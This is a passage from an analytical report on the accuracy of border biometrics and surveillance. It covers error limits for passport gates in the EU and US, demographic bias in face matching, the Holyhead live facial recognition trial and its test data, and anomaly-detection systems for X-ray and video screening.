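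Defenders usually reply that the clothes are a form of protest. Schneier quotes the commentator Bell, who agrees that nobody has properly tested these products but calls fashion "a visible sign of resistance". In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, Nicole Scheller of the brand Urban Privacy argues that eye-catching designs draw attention to surveillance, and Didero complains that people can refuse cookies online but cannot opt out of cameras in the street. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, also judges the clothes more useful as a statement about privacy than as reliable protection.

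This argument defends the clothes when buyers know that the pattern may fail, since a shirt can express a protest without defeating a camera. It doesn't excuse a seller who promises concealment, because the people most likely to rely on that promise have the most to lose. A demonstrator, for example, might leave their face uncovered because they believe their sweater will conceal them.

Sellers could answer much of Schneier's objection by stating which model and version they tested, whether it detects people or identifies faces, how many people wore the garment, the distances and angles, and the share of frames in which the garment worked. They would also need to date the statement, since the next software update could make it wrong.

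## Passport gates: choosing how strict the face match should be

The operator of a passport gate has to decide how many honest travellers to send to an officer in order to keep impostors out. Authorities in Europe and the United States have each set limits on both kinds of error, and the results of a large US test are public.

### The limits in Europe

Frontex guidelines require automated gates to keep the false match rate at or below 0.1% ("SHALL") and recommend that, at the same threshold, the software reject no more than 5% of rightful passport holders ("SHOULD NOT"). An operator who cannot meet both limits is therefore supposed to reject more rightful holders rather than exceed the false match limit.

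The Entry/Exit System has tighter limits. This EU database records when short-stay visitors from outside the EU enter and leave, and border authorities use it to check a visitor's live face against a stored image. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires a false non-match rate below 1% for faces, and below 0.5% for fingerprints, at a false match rate of 0.05%. The EU began introducing the system in October 2025 and set April 2026 for full operation. A European Union (2025) decision on the matching service that several EU databases share also cites performance requirements from 2021, so the 2019 figures may not be the only ones in force.

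The Commission's limit on the false match rate is half of Frontex's, but the two bodies measure the rate differently. Frontex recommends that a gate briefly keep the passport photos of the last ten travellers, without names, and compare each new live face with all ten. People close together in a queue have often come off the same plane, and some are related, so they tend to look more alike than people chosen at random. For the Entry/Exit System, the EU agency eu-LISA compares a traveller's face with others drawn at random from the database. At the same threshold, the random method will usually produce a lower false match rate.

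Frontex wants at least 30,000 of these comparisons, which takes about 3,000 travellers. If the true rate is 0.1%, they should produce about 30 false matches. If the comparisons were independent, that would place the rate between roughly 0.06% and 0.14%, but each face appears in about 20 of them, so the real uncertainty is greater. Neither method accounts for a thief with several stolen passports, who would choose the one whose photo looks most like them.

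eu-LISA can measure the other error, false rejection, only if someone confirms by other means that the rejected traveller was the rightful person. It must measure error rates at least monthly, whereas Frontex suggests that gate operators check theirs continuously or, for example, once a year. Frontex also warns operators not to rely on the supplier's figures alone and recommends a test by an independent laboratory or an official agency. eu-LISA argues in a policy brief that the EU needs to be able to run such tests itself.

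### One hundred thousand genuine travellers

Suppose 100,000 people use a set of gates, each with their own passport. At a false non-match rate of 5%, the gates refer 5,000 of them to an officer, and at 1% they refer 1,000. The table also shows the officers' time, assuming each check takes two minutes.

| Source of referrals | Travellers referred | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate of 5% | 5,000 | 167 hours |
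| False non-match rate of 1% | 1,000 | 33 hours |
| Attack detection at an equal error rate of 12.5% | 12,500 | 417 hours |
| False non-match rate of 1% plus that attack detection | about 13,400 | 446 hours |

The 12.5% is the best result of the face-only methods in the T-shirt experiments. The last row assumes that the two errors are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 13.4%

The 12.5% comes from a laboratory test of an attack that was not in the methods' training data. Deployed gates use other products and settings, and an operator can choose a threshold that flags far fewer genuine travellers but misses more fakes. Still, an operator who has reduced false non-matches from 5% to 1% can easily lose that gain to a poor check for fakes. Even a check that wrongly flagged only 1% of travellers would roughly double the referrals.

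The benefit depends on how many attackers there are. If one person wearing such a shirt joined the 100,000, the check would have an 87.5% chance of catching them and would also stop 12,500 others.

Frontex recommends that gates also compare the photo in the passport's chip with the one printed on the page, to find forged pages. Security features in the page make about 10% of genuine pairs fail, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in this example. Frontex therefore treats a failure as a reason for the officer to look more closely at the printed photo.

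The first two rows of the table assume that the error rate applies to a traveller's whole visit to the gate. In Frontex's flow chart, however, the gate goes on taking pictures until one matches or time runs out. If three attempts were independent, the share of genuine travellers who failed all three would be

0.05³ = 0.0125%

or about 13 people instead of 5,000. An impostor would also get three chances, which would raise the false match rate from 0.1% to almost 0.3%. In practice the attempts are far from independent, because a nine-year-old passport photo is just as old at the third attempt. Repeated attempts mostly help people who blinked or looked away. An operator therefore has to measure both errors over the whole visit, since the rates for single comparisons can mislead in either direction.

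### What the US exit system achieved

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs a face-matching system called the Traveler Verification Service. At boarding gates, it searches a gallery of the flight's expected passengers. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2020 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports the accuracy CBP required and what its testers measured in 2019. The table compares these figures with the European limits.

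| System | False matches | Genuine travellers not matched |
|---|---|---|
| Automated gates, Frontex limit | 0.1% | 5% |
| Entry/Exit System, European Commission limit | 0.05% | 1% |
| US exit, CBP's limit | 0.1% | 10% |
| US exit, measured | 0.0092% | 2% |

CBP allowed twice as many failed matches as Frontex, but its limit on false matches is stricter than it looks because it applies to a search of the whole gallery. If a flight has 200 passengers and the comparisons are independent, the measured rate works out at

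0.0092% / 200 = 0.000046%

per pair of faces, or one false match in about 2.2 million comparisons. The system thus matched 98% of the travellers it photographed at a threshold far stricter than either European limit demands.

The false match figure is well supported, because CBP's testers searched the faces of more than 600,000 travellers in the gallery of an earlier flight, where none of them should have appeared. A rate of 0.0092% means about 55 of them matched someone anyway. The Congressional Research Service (2021) quotes a similar CBP estimate of 0.0103%, and notes that CBP did not give it a false negative rate.

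The 98% leaves out everyone whom the system failed to photograph. CBP's target was to photograph 97% of the foreign travellers covered by the programme, but on participating flights it managed only about 80%. Some cameras broke down, some gates had incorrectly configured systems, and airline staff let families and wheelchair users skip the camera to speed up boarding. Of 100,000 such travellers, the system would have confirmed

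100,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 78,400

and left 21,600 to a manual check. Only 1,600 of those are failed matches, so loosening the threshold would have made almost no difference.

GAO staff watched five flights in 2019. On one, the system could not match about a quarter of the travellers even after repeated attempts. After GAO pointed this out, CBP investigated and traced the problem to the cameras and lighting at the gate. CBP's own monitoring relied mainly on a random sample of two flights per airport per week, so a badly lit gate could go unnoticed for weeks.

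According to GAO (2022), CBP has since dropped the 97% target because airlines take part voluntarily and it lacks the staff to monitor every gate. The decision is understandable, but the target was the only one of these figures that revealed the system's largest weakness.

The programme has grown since the test. It covered departures at 27 US airports in May 2020 and at 66 by October 2026, and CBP now uses face matching for entry at every US airport with international arrivals, according to McConvey (2026) in *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*. A federal rule of October 2025 expands the photographing of foreign nationals on entry and exit, and the system is planned to take three to five years to complete, according to EB-5 Insights' *CBP will soon require photos biometrics from foreign nationals* (2025).

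Newer accuracy figures are less detailed. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* cites tests by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, in which such systems worked more than 99% of the time on average. An average that high does not rule out a gate like the one GAO found.

### How much stricter a gate could be

NIST's tests suggest that the European limits are now easy to meet with photos of reasonable quality. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* mentions separate NIST rankings, as of January 2026, for border photos compared with visa photos, with other border photos and with kiosk photos, and for heads turned by 45 degrees or more.

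The Iris ID algorithm mentioned at the start of this report was far from the best in its test. It rejected just over 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate 500 times lower than the Commission's limit and 1,000 times lower than Frontex's. At the Commission's looser setting, it would reject fewer, probably less than 1%.

The best algorithms had reached that level by 2020 on better photos. They missed between 0.25% and 0.35% of genuine pairs in NIST's visa and police photos, with a false match rate of one in a million for the visa photos, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*.

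The age of a gate's software therefore matters as much as its threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, compares algorithms on photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photos, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. Grother advises regular updates but notes that very poor photos, ageing over long periods, children's faces and injuries still cause errors. Twins are also a problem, and a common one, as twins and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022.

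An operator with a recent algorithm and good cameras could therefore set a threshold well above the one needed to meet Frontex's limit while referring only a few more travellers to officers. With old software or bad lighting, the same threshold could send a large share of travellers to officers.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

At the same threshold, false match rates differ greatly between groups. Grother gives figures for one algorithm, comparing pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country.

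| Both men born in | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The algorithm's overall false match rate at this threshold was about 1 in 33,000. Every group in the table has a higher rate, presumably because the overall rate also covers pairs who look nothing alike, such as Polish and Ghanaian men, whom the software confused in no more than about one comparison in a million. The rate for Ghanaian pairs is more than 20 times the overall rate. If the same ratio held at Frontex's limit of 0.1%, about 2% of Ghanaian pairs would falsely match, although the ratio can change with the threshold.

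These results are for one algorithm, but NIST found the same tendency in a 2019 study of more than 200 algorithms and 18 million photos. According to GAO, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. They were more common among people of West African, East African and Asian origin, and among women, the elderly and children. Algorithms developed in China made fewer of these errors with East Asian faces, which suggests that training data plays a part. NIST says one possible cause is that the training photos included too few people from some groups.

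False negatives varied less, generally by a factor of under three. Photos taken at border crossings produced more false negatives for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, perhaps because bright backgrounds left dark skin underexposed.

A high false match rate makes a stolen Ghanaian passport easier for another Ghanaian to use, but it does not delay a Ghanaian traveller with a genuine passport. The remedy is a stricter threshold or an algorithm trained on more varied faces.

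DHS replied to GAO that CBP uses one of the best algorithms in NIST's tests, with differences in false positives too small to detect. CBP's own analysis found that citizenship, age and gender had a negligible effect on matching. The Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Entry-Exit System* explains that CBP uses citizenship as a stand-in for race and ethnicity, on which it collects no data. CBP's analysis therefore could not reveal a difference between Black and white US citizens.

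The mix of passengers on a flight also matters. NIST warns that differences between groups grow in some gallery searches when both the gallery and the people searched include many members of an affected group. With an algorithm like Grother's example, a flight to Accra would probably produce more mix-ups between passengers than one to Warsaw.

### Who gains from a failed match

Concealment does little to help a traveller through a gate with a barrier, because an officer steps in when the match fails. Under Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), the officer can also send the traveller to a second, more thorough check. Impersonation is the main threat because, if it succeeds, the gate opens without an officer's involvement.

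An impersonator may not need a disguise. Grother describes morphing, in which a passport photo blends two people's faces. If a passport office accepts the photo, either person may match it at a gate. The risk is greatest where applicants supply their own photos. Software that examines only the photo can recognise familiar kinds of morph but does badly with new ones. A gate has an advantage because it can also compare the photo with a live face. A stricter threshold should help too, since each person resembles the blend less than they would resemble an unaltered photo of themselves.

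All this assumes that the officer's check is at least as good as the machine's. If it is weaker, an impostor may be more likely to get past the officer than the gate, so officers' errors limit what a strict threshold can achieve.

At US boarding gates, a failed match has milder consequences, since airline staff deal with it and CBP officers are generally not present. The system can notify officers, but the 2019 test found that they did not respond, because the message contained nothing they could act on. In an earlier version of the exit process, an officer took a foreign traveller's fingerprints if the face did not match, according to DHS's *Traveler Verification Service*.

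Even so, a departing passenger gains little by avoiding recognition. The airline still reports the departure, and CBP records it as "reported" instead of "confirmed". Impersonation could do more damage, because someone who left under another person's name would create a confirmed departure for a person still in the country. So the argument holds at boarding gates, though mainly because avoiding recognition gains so little. On arrival in the United States, it holds for the original reason, since AFCEA reports that a traveller whom the system cannot match goes through traditional inspection.

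A failed match raises no suspicion when a visitor first registers in the Entry/Exit System. The authorities can search the whole database for an earlier record under another name, but for a genuine first-time visitor the correct result is no match. Someone with a damaging earlier record would therefore benefit from concealment, just as a wanted person would in front of a watchlist camera.

The Commission sets accuracy limits for these searches when they use fingerprints alone or fingerprints and face together, but not when they use the face alone. With both, the system must miss fewer than 1% of people already on record, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Using both is a sensible defence because disguising the face doesn't change the fingerprints. At that false positive rate, the system would still wrongly match about 100 of every 100,000 genuine newcomers.

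### Gates without a door

CBP also wants to photograph members of Global Entry, a programme for travellers it has approved in advance, as they walk past without stopping. *Global Entry trials new camera capture tech at 6 major airports* (Cudahy, 2026) described trials of the system in June. By September, CBP was seeking the technology for 38 airport terminals, according to *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026). In November, Philadelphia became the first airport to adopt a new Global Entry arrival process that uses face matching, according to *Philadelphia International Airport first to deploy U.S. CBP’s new Global Entry arrival* (Falconer, 2026).

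Faces are harder to match when travellers are walking. Grother expects face recognition to work within certain limits, including a head turn of no more than about 5 degrees to the side. Both error rates rise at a given threshold as the head turns further. An operator who then tightens the threshold to keep false matches down will refer even more genuine travellers. Taking many pictures and using the most frontal one can partly compensate.

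Concealment could also become more useful. A closed gate stops everyone the software has not matched, but in an open corridor someone has to notice the failure and pick the right person out of a moving group. In the trials Cudahy describes, travellers still speak briefly with an officer, so a disguise gains them little. However, a senior CBP official told The Points Guy that the agency's aim is for trusted travellers "to walk through and not stop at all".

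If CBP achieves that, the system will need to count the people who pass as well as match their faces, because software that never detected a face would not record a failed match. A person detector used for counting could be fooled by clothing that hides its wearer, but printed patterns would not affect a floor sensor or a light beam. A door that opened only after a match would be simpler still, but travellers might have to slow down for it.

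## Live facial recognition at Holyhead port

The UK Home Office has tried live facial recognition on ferry passengers at Holyhead, a port in north Wales with regular sailings from Dublin. By the end of February 2026, the system had scanned 10,264 faces and raised two alerts, both for people on the watchlist. These figures don't show how many wanted people the system missed. The absence of false alerts also depends on a strict threshold, which makes it easier for people to avoid recognition by hiding their faces.

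### A camera where there are few other checks

Britain and Ireland belong to the Common Travel Area, so people travelling between them face few border controls. The Home Office chose Holyhead because intelligence showed that people were using this route to return in breach of deportation orders, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. A ferry passenger whom the Holyhead camera fails to match keeps walking, whereas a passport gate stops a traveller it cannot match.

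Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that runs the trials, began with a watchlist limited to people under deportation orders. South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police were to supply the staff and equipment, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with POC at ports* (2025). The February 2026 policy (Immigration Enforcement, 2026) also allows the watchlist to include people wanted by prosecutors or courts for immigration-related crimes.

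The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) call for a minimum threshold "above 0.64" for raising an alert, but operators have used exactly 0.64. The false alert rate must also not exceed 0.1%, or one false alert per 1,000 people.

Immigration Enforcement sets no such limit for misses. It warns operators against concentrating on the detection rate, the share of listed people the system recognises, because that could produce more false alerts than officers can handle.

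### Two alerts in 10,264 faces

The official results table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), also covers February despite its title. The last column below applies the rule of three to its figures.

| Dates | Watchlist | Faces seen | True alerts | False alerts | False alert rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 November 2025 | 1,942 | 2,038 | 0 | 0 | up to 0.15% |
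| 27–29 November 2025 | about 4,870 | 5,474 | 2 | 0 | up to 0.05% |
| 24–26 February 2026 | 6,535 | 2,752 | 0 | 0 | up to 0.11% |
| All | | 10,264 | 2 | 0 | up to 0.03% |

The first three days do not show that the system met the 0.1% ceiling. If the true rate had been exactly 0.1%, there would still have been a 13% chance of no false alerts among 2,038 faces.

The deployments provide stronger evidence when combined. The 10,264 faces may include some people more than once, since passengers make return trips and two cameras were running in late November. But even if everyone appeared three times, the limit would be about 0.09%, still just below the ceiling.

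Misses are harder to count because the software does not record wanted people it fails to recognise. Immigration Enforcement acknowledges that it can measure the detection rate only by putting volunteers on a test watchlist and having them walk past the camera. It describes these tests as regular in its policy, but the results table has no column for them.

The lack of alerts in February could therefore mean that nobody on the list travelled, or that the camera missed those who did. The camera ran for only about an hour in total, in ten short sessions. The Home Office had announced the trial a week ahead on the programme's web page (Immigration Enforcement, 2025), so a wanted person could have travelled at another time.

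Two of the February entries each record a successful intervention and an arrest or other outcome, but no alert. The procedures require officers to record people they approach without an alert, so officers may have picked out these two passengers themselves. If either was on the watchlist, the system missed that passenger.

*Holyhead Port*, a parliamentary answer by the Home Office minister Jones (2026), gives the budget for the November trials as £50,000. That is £25,000 for each of the two alerts, only one of which led to an arrest. Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked The Detail how it could be proportionate to scan more than 10,000 people with no connection to wrongdoing. Her objection is to the scanning itself, so a low false alert rate does not address it. The Home Office replies that the technology is essential to the integrity of the immigration system. Under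 its rules, the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't set off an alert.

### The test behind the threshold

Immigration Enforcement relies on a study of police software for evidence of accuracy. The study was done by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), volunteers walked past live police cameras in London and Cardiff a total of about 4,000 times in summer 2022. The team later ran the video through NEC's NeoFace software. They added the volunteers' photos to a list of about 178,000 police photos to measure detection, and left them off the list to measure false alerts.

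| Threshold | Listed people detected | False alert rate, list of 178,000 | Estimate for 10,000 | Estimate for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | below 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 0.002% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |

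The estimates assume that false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list.

Immigration Enforcement's policy quotes the 89% detection rate, which was measured at a threshold of 0.60. At the 0.64 used in Holyhead, the rate was 79%. Part of the difference comes from the looser face detection settings used for the 89% figure, which let the software process poorer-quality faces and faces turned further to the side. With those settings held constant, the stricter threshold lowered detection from 85% to 79%. The test therefore suggests that the Holyhead system misses about one listed person in five, rather than the one in nine implied by the 89% rate.

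The evidence on false alerts is stronger. Zero false alerts in 4,000 passes is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.075% for the long list, or about 0.004% for a list of 10,000. But the passes came from only about 400 people, and counting each person as a single trial raises these limits tenfold, to 0.75% and 0.04%. The 0.04% limit is still under the ceiling, and the Holyhead lists were shorter than 10,000, so the absence of false alerts at Holyhead is roughly what one would expect from this test.

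At a threshold of 0.60, the detection rate was 91% for Asian volunteers, 89% for white volunteers and 86% for black volunteers. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the gap between black women (83%) and everyone else (90%) came very close, with a p-value of 0.051. Immigration Enforcement's conclusion that the system "is not biased towards any race or gender" is too strong, because a test of this size can fail to detect a real difference.

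The threshold makes a large difference to false alerts. At 0.56, 33 volunteers set off at least one. Of these, 22 were black, eight Asian and three white, although black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. At 0.64 there were no false alerts, so the test cannot show that the software treats all groups equally at that threshold. The stricter threshold reduces false alerts for black passengers mainly by making them rare for everyone.

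Some conditions at a ferry port could be harder than those in the test. Detection was 91% in lighter crowds but 85% when more than 70 people a minute walked towards the camera. On the busiest day it was 77% for people shorter than 170 centimetres, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view. Ferry passengers tend to arrive in bursts. On 24 February, Holyhead's single camera captured 653 faces in nine minutes, or about 73 a minute.

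The volunteers' photos on the list were also recent and high-quality, whereas a deported person's photo may be years old. The volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses, but the team asked them not to look down at their phones. Mansfield notes that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces and that the study did not try to measure this. The 79% therefore applies to people who are not trying to hide their faces.

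### Eighty-nine per cent or fifty-one

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later ran the same videos through software from another company, Corsight. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software detected 89% of listed people at a threshold of 55, which is on a different scale from NEC's. The estimated false alert rate was 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000. The two companies' products performed about equally well in these tests.

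Essex Police, which used the Corsight software, also had it tested in the field with paid actors. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Biometric Update's report on the University of Cambridge's research for the force. False alerts were extremely rare in this test too.

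The cameras, their positions and the photos on the list could all have contributed to the difference. Nothing indicates that Holyhead used Corsight's software, so the 50.7% doesn't directly apply to the port. But one product scored 89% in one test and 51% in another, so the 79% measured on London and Cardiff streets is a weak guide to accuracy at a ferry terminal in February. Publishing the results of the volunteer tests at Holyhead would resolve much of the uncertainty about accuracy there.

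### Ten wanted people in 100,000

Whether most alerts are correct depends on the base rate, the share of passengers who are on the watchlist, as well as on the software. Suppose 100,000 passengers pass the camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 89% of the ten, it raises about nine true alerts. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, the other 99,990 passengers set off about 100 false alerts.

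share of alerts that are true = 8.9 / (8.9 + 100) ≈ 8%

| Assumption | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% detected, false alert rate at the 0.1% ceiling | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 89% detected, 0.017% (NPL test at 0.60, looser face detection) | 9 | 17 | 34% |
| 79% detected, 0.004% (upper estimate at 0.64) | 8 | 4 | 66% |

A system can therefore raise no alert for 99.9% of innocent passengers and still be wrong in eleven out of twelve alerts, because innocent passengers far outnumber wanted ones.

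A rate of ten in 100,000 is plausible for a port. Two true alerts in 10,264 faces is about 20 per 100,000, although with so few alerts the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 70. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records two true alerts among 12,113 faces at Manchester Airport on 14 January 2026. A few weeks earlier, the police system had raised 14 among 21,818 faces in the city centre, about four times as many per face. None of these alerts was false.

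The 0.1% ceiling is therefore too loose for this kind of search. It would allow about 100 false alerts in the example, while 0.01% would allow ten, about one for each true alert. According to the NPL test, the system could meet the lower ceiling at 0.64 with the current list, though counting each volunteer only once leaves some doubt. Officers check the images before anyone approaches a passenger, so not every false alert leads to a stop, but each one takes up officers' time.

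### What it costs to look for hidden faces

An operator who suspects that wanted people are hiding their faces can lower the threshold. The NPL table allows a rough estimate of how many more false alarms this would cause. If a disguise lowers its wearer's score by 0.08, the system would need a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.64 to recognise disguised people as often as it now recognises undisguised ones.

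Now suppose that two of the ten wanted passengers wear this disguise, that the system misses both at 0.64, and that the list has 10,000 entries.

| | Threshold 0.64 | Threshold 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised wanted people found, of 8 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Disguised wanted people found, of 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Innocent passengers who set off an alert | 4 at most | about 65 |

At the lower threshold, the system finds about three more wanted people and raises at least 60 more false alerts, or more than 20 for each extra person found. The share of true alerts falls from at least 61% to about 12%.

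The ceiling would not prevent this change, since 65 false alerts among 100,000 passengers is only 0.065%. An average would also not show which passengers are affected most. If false alerts were split between ethnic groups in the same proportions as the 33 volunteers who set them off, the rate for black passengers would be about 0.15%, above the ceiling.

NPL found a similar pattern with the Corsight software. At a threshold of 50, the estimated false alert rate for a list of 18,000 was about 0.05% overall but 0.27% for black women. Only ten volunteers had false alerts at that setting, so the figure for black women is very uncertain. NPL nevertheless judged the setting inequitable because the false alerts differed significantly between groups and the rate for black women exceeded 0.1%.

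Mansfield gave MPs the same warning about the NEC software. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* quotes him as saying that, at low thresholds, it "starts showing a bias against Black males and females combined". He said he did not believe the police used such thresholds.

A score reduction of 0.08 is also small for a disguise. Zolfi's computed mask lowered the average score from about 0.7 to about 0.1 in digital tests, though with different software. If a disguised face matches the wearer's photo no better than a stranger's face does, a threshold low enough to catch the wearer would flag nearly everyone. Lowering the threshold also can't help if the software never detects the face, because it then produces no score.

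For faces that are only turned away or poorly lit, loosening the face detection settings may be a better first step than lowering the threshold. In the NEC test, looser settings raised detection from 85% to 89% and false alerts on the long list from 0.25% to 0.30%. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.58 gave 88% detection and 0.48% false alerts. But looser settings give the computer more faces to process, which can force it to skip video frames. Immigration Enforcement also suggests placing cameras nearer face height and using an "attractor" to draw people's eyes towards the camera.

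Under the Home Office procedures, officers can't make anyone walk through the area the camera covers, and avoiding it is not enough on its own to justify further inquiry. They may still approach someone whose behaviour is suspicious for other reasons. The rule protects people who object to being scanned, and presumably also those wearing a scarf against the wind, but it makes concealment more useful at Holyhead than at a passport gate.

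### A wider watchlist

The Home Office updated its rules on 8 October 2026. Immigration officers may now use live facial recognition for administrative cases, meaning suspected non-criminal breaches of immigration rules, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The new policy requires a specific justification and a restricted watchlist, and prohibits enforcement action based on an automated alert alone. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) also lists accuracy thresholds. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches is different in kind from looking for criminals.

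The Home Office is also considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). On 4 November, the day before that report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

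If the new categories make the watchlist much longer, the reassuring estimates for 10,000 entries will no longer apply. The list more than tripled between early November and February. In the NPL test, with 178,000 entries and a threshold of 0.60, the false alert rate was about three times the ceiling. At 0.64 the same list produced no false alerts, but so few volunteers took part that the true rate could still exceed the ceiling.

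A longer list would also produce more true matches, but some of the people matched may not belong on it. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, points to past errors in the Home Office's digital visa records and warns that using the same databases for watchlists could lead officers to stop people wrongly. The software would then correctly match a face to a record that contained an error, and the results table would presumably count a true alert. A higher threshold would not prevent this error, and a better camera would make officers more likely to stop the person.

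Narita wants the Home Office to explain how it finds and corrects these errors before it uses the data to target people. The Dispute Index reports that Computer Weekly asked the department about this and received no response.

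## Cameras and X-ray systems that flag what looks unusual

The Holyhead camera searches for particular people, so it needs a photo of each one. Anomaly detection needs only examples of what is normal, so in principle it can detect a hiding place that no smuggler has used before. It also flags harmless oddities, which could include an adversarial pattern on someone's clothes.

### How the software scores an image

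Developers collect many images of ordinary traffic, such as X-ray scans of cars in which officers found nothing illegal. They then train a neural network to compress each image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network learns to rebuild accurately only what appears often in those images, such as seats, doors and fuel tanks.

The software then puts each new image through the network and compares the rebuilt version with the original:

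score = average over all pixels of (actual value − rebuilt value)²

If someone has hidden a parcel in a door, the network tends to rebuild an ordinary door, and the difference raises the score. Video software often predicts the next frame from the previous ones instead, and scores how much the real frame differs from the prediction. A person running through a hall where everyone else walks would get a high score.

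Averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small anomaly. If the parcel covers 1% of the image and the error there is 50 times the usual one, the score rises by only 49%. The software can use the highest error in any small region instead, but then each image has many chances to exceed the threshold, as a face does when it is compared with a long watchlist.

To set the threshold, an operator might score 10,000 ordinary vehicles and choose the 99th percentile, the value that only 100 of them exceed. If later traffic resembles this sample, the software will flag 1% of innocent vehicles, even on days with no smugglers. A better model flags the same share of innocent vehicles but misses fewer that carry contraband, because more of those score above the threshold.

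At San Ysidro in California, the busiest US land crossing, about 41,000 passenger vehicles arrive each day, so this threshold would flag about 410 innocent ones. For video, the number of flags also depends on what the 1% refers to. If it refers to frames, a camera that records ten frames a second, or 864,000 a day, would flag 8,640 of them daily. Many of those frames would belong to the same event, but a fence camera would still need a far stricter threshold.

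False alarms don't affect everyone equally. Suppose 2% of vehicles are unusual but harmless, such as vans converted for wheelchairs, and the software flags 20% of them. These vehicles then account for 0.4 percentage points of the overall 1% false alarm rate, and the rate for all other vehicles is about 0.6%. The vans' owners would face a search more than 30 times as often as other drivers, perhaps on one trip in five. Video software can have the same effect on people. Weckert told Koebler that cameras of the kind used in Berlin can detect someone lying on the ground, so they could alert the police to homeless people.

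### Detectors that look for named things

A detector trained on named threats, by contrast, learns from many labelled examples of each category and reports only those categories. A harmless oddity triggers an alarm only if it resembles one of those threats, but a new kind of threat may well get past. The printed T-shirts were a new kind of threat, and anomaly detection did only slightly better on them than the networks trained on other fakes.

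The surveillance towers on US borders seem to be mostly of this second type. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports that DHS planned to install AI upgrades in 148 uncrewed camera towers in 2026 and to add 50 new ones. A vice-president of GDIT, a company competing for the work, said its supplier had trained models to recognise a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle and a person with a bulging backpack. Another CBP system checks whether photos and video from the field show humans and sends officers the result, FedScoop reports. Although a person is unusual in an empty desert, the software detects one by recognising what people look like, rather than by learning how the desert normally looks and flagging a change.

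The word "anomaly" in official documents doesn't show which method a system uses. CBP wants algorithms that help officers find anomalies in X-ray images of vehicles, and it awarded three development contracts in 2023. A 2022 planning document, described in FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border*, uses the term "automated threat recognition" for the same technology. One of the planned algorithms would only detect whether a truck or trailer was empty.

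CBP said it would give developers about a million images of trucks and cars. A spokesperson later told FedScoop that the agency was still helping the companies move from testing to "operational readiness". In April 2026, CBP posted a request to industry, again seeking AI to detect anomalies in large X-ray scans because it has more data than its staff can analyse, according to CDO Magazine.

### What the agencies publish about errors

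The 2025 law enforcement entries in DHS's public inventory of its AI systems include "Anomaly Detections" and a "Passport Anomaly Model", according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS classed 35 of the law enforcement entries as "high impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

The inventory is a poor source for error rates. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* analyzed an earlier edition and found that only 16% of the systems built by contractors came with any information about performance. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, adds that DHS left some fields blank, including how it would monitor the systems. Shah runs a group that campaigns against these tools, but this claim is easy to check against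 the inventory.

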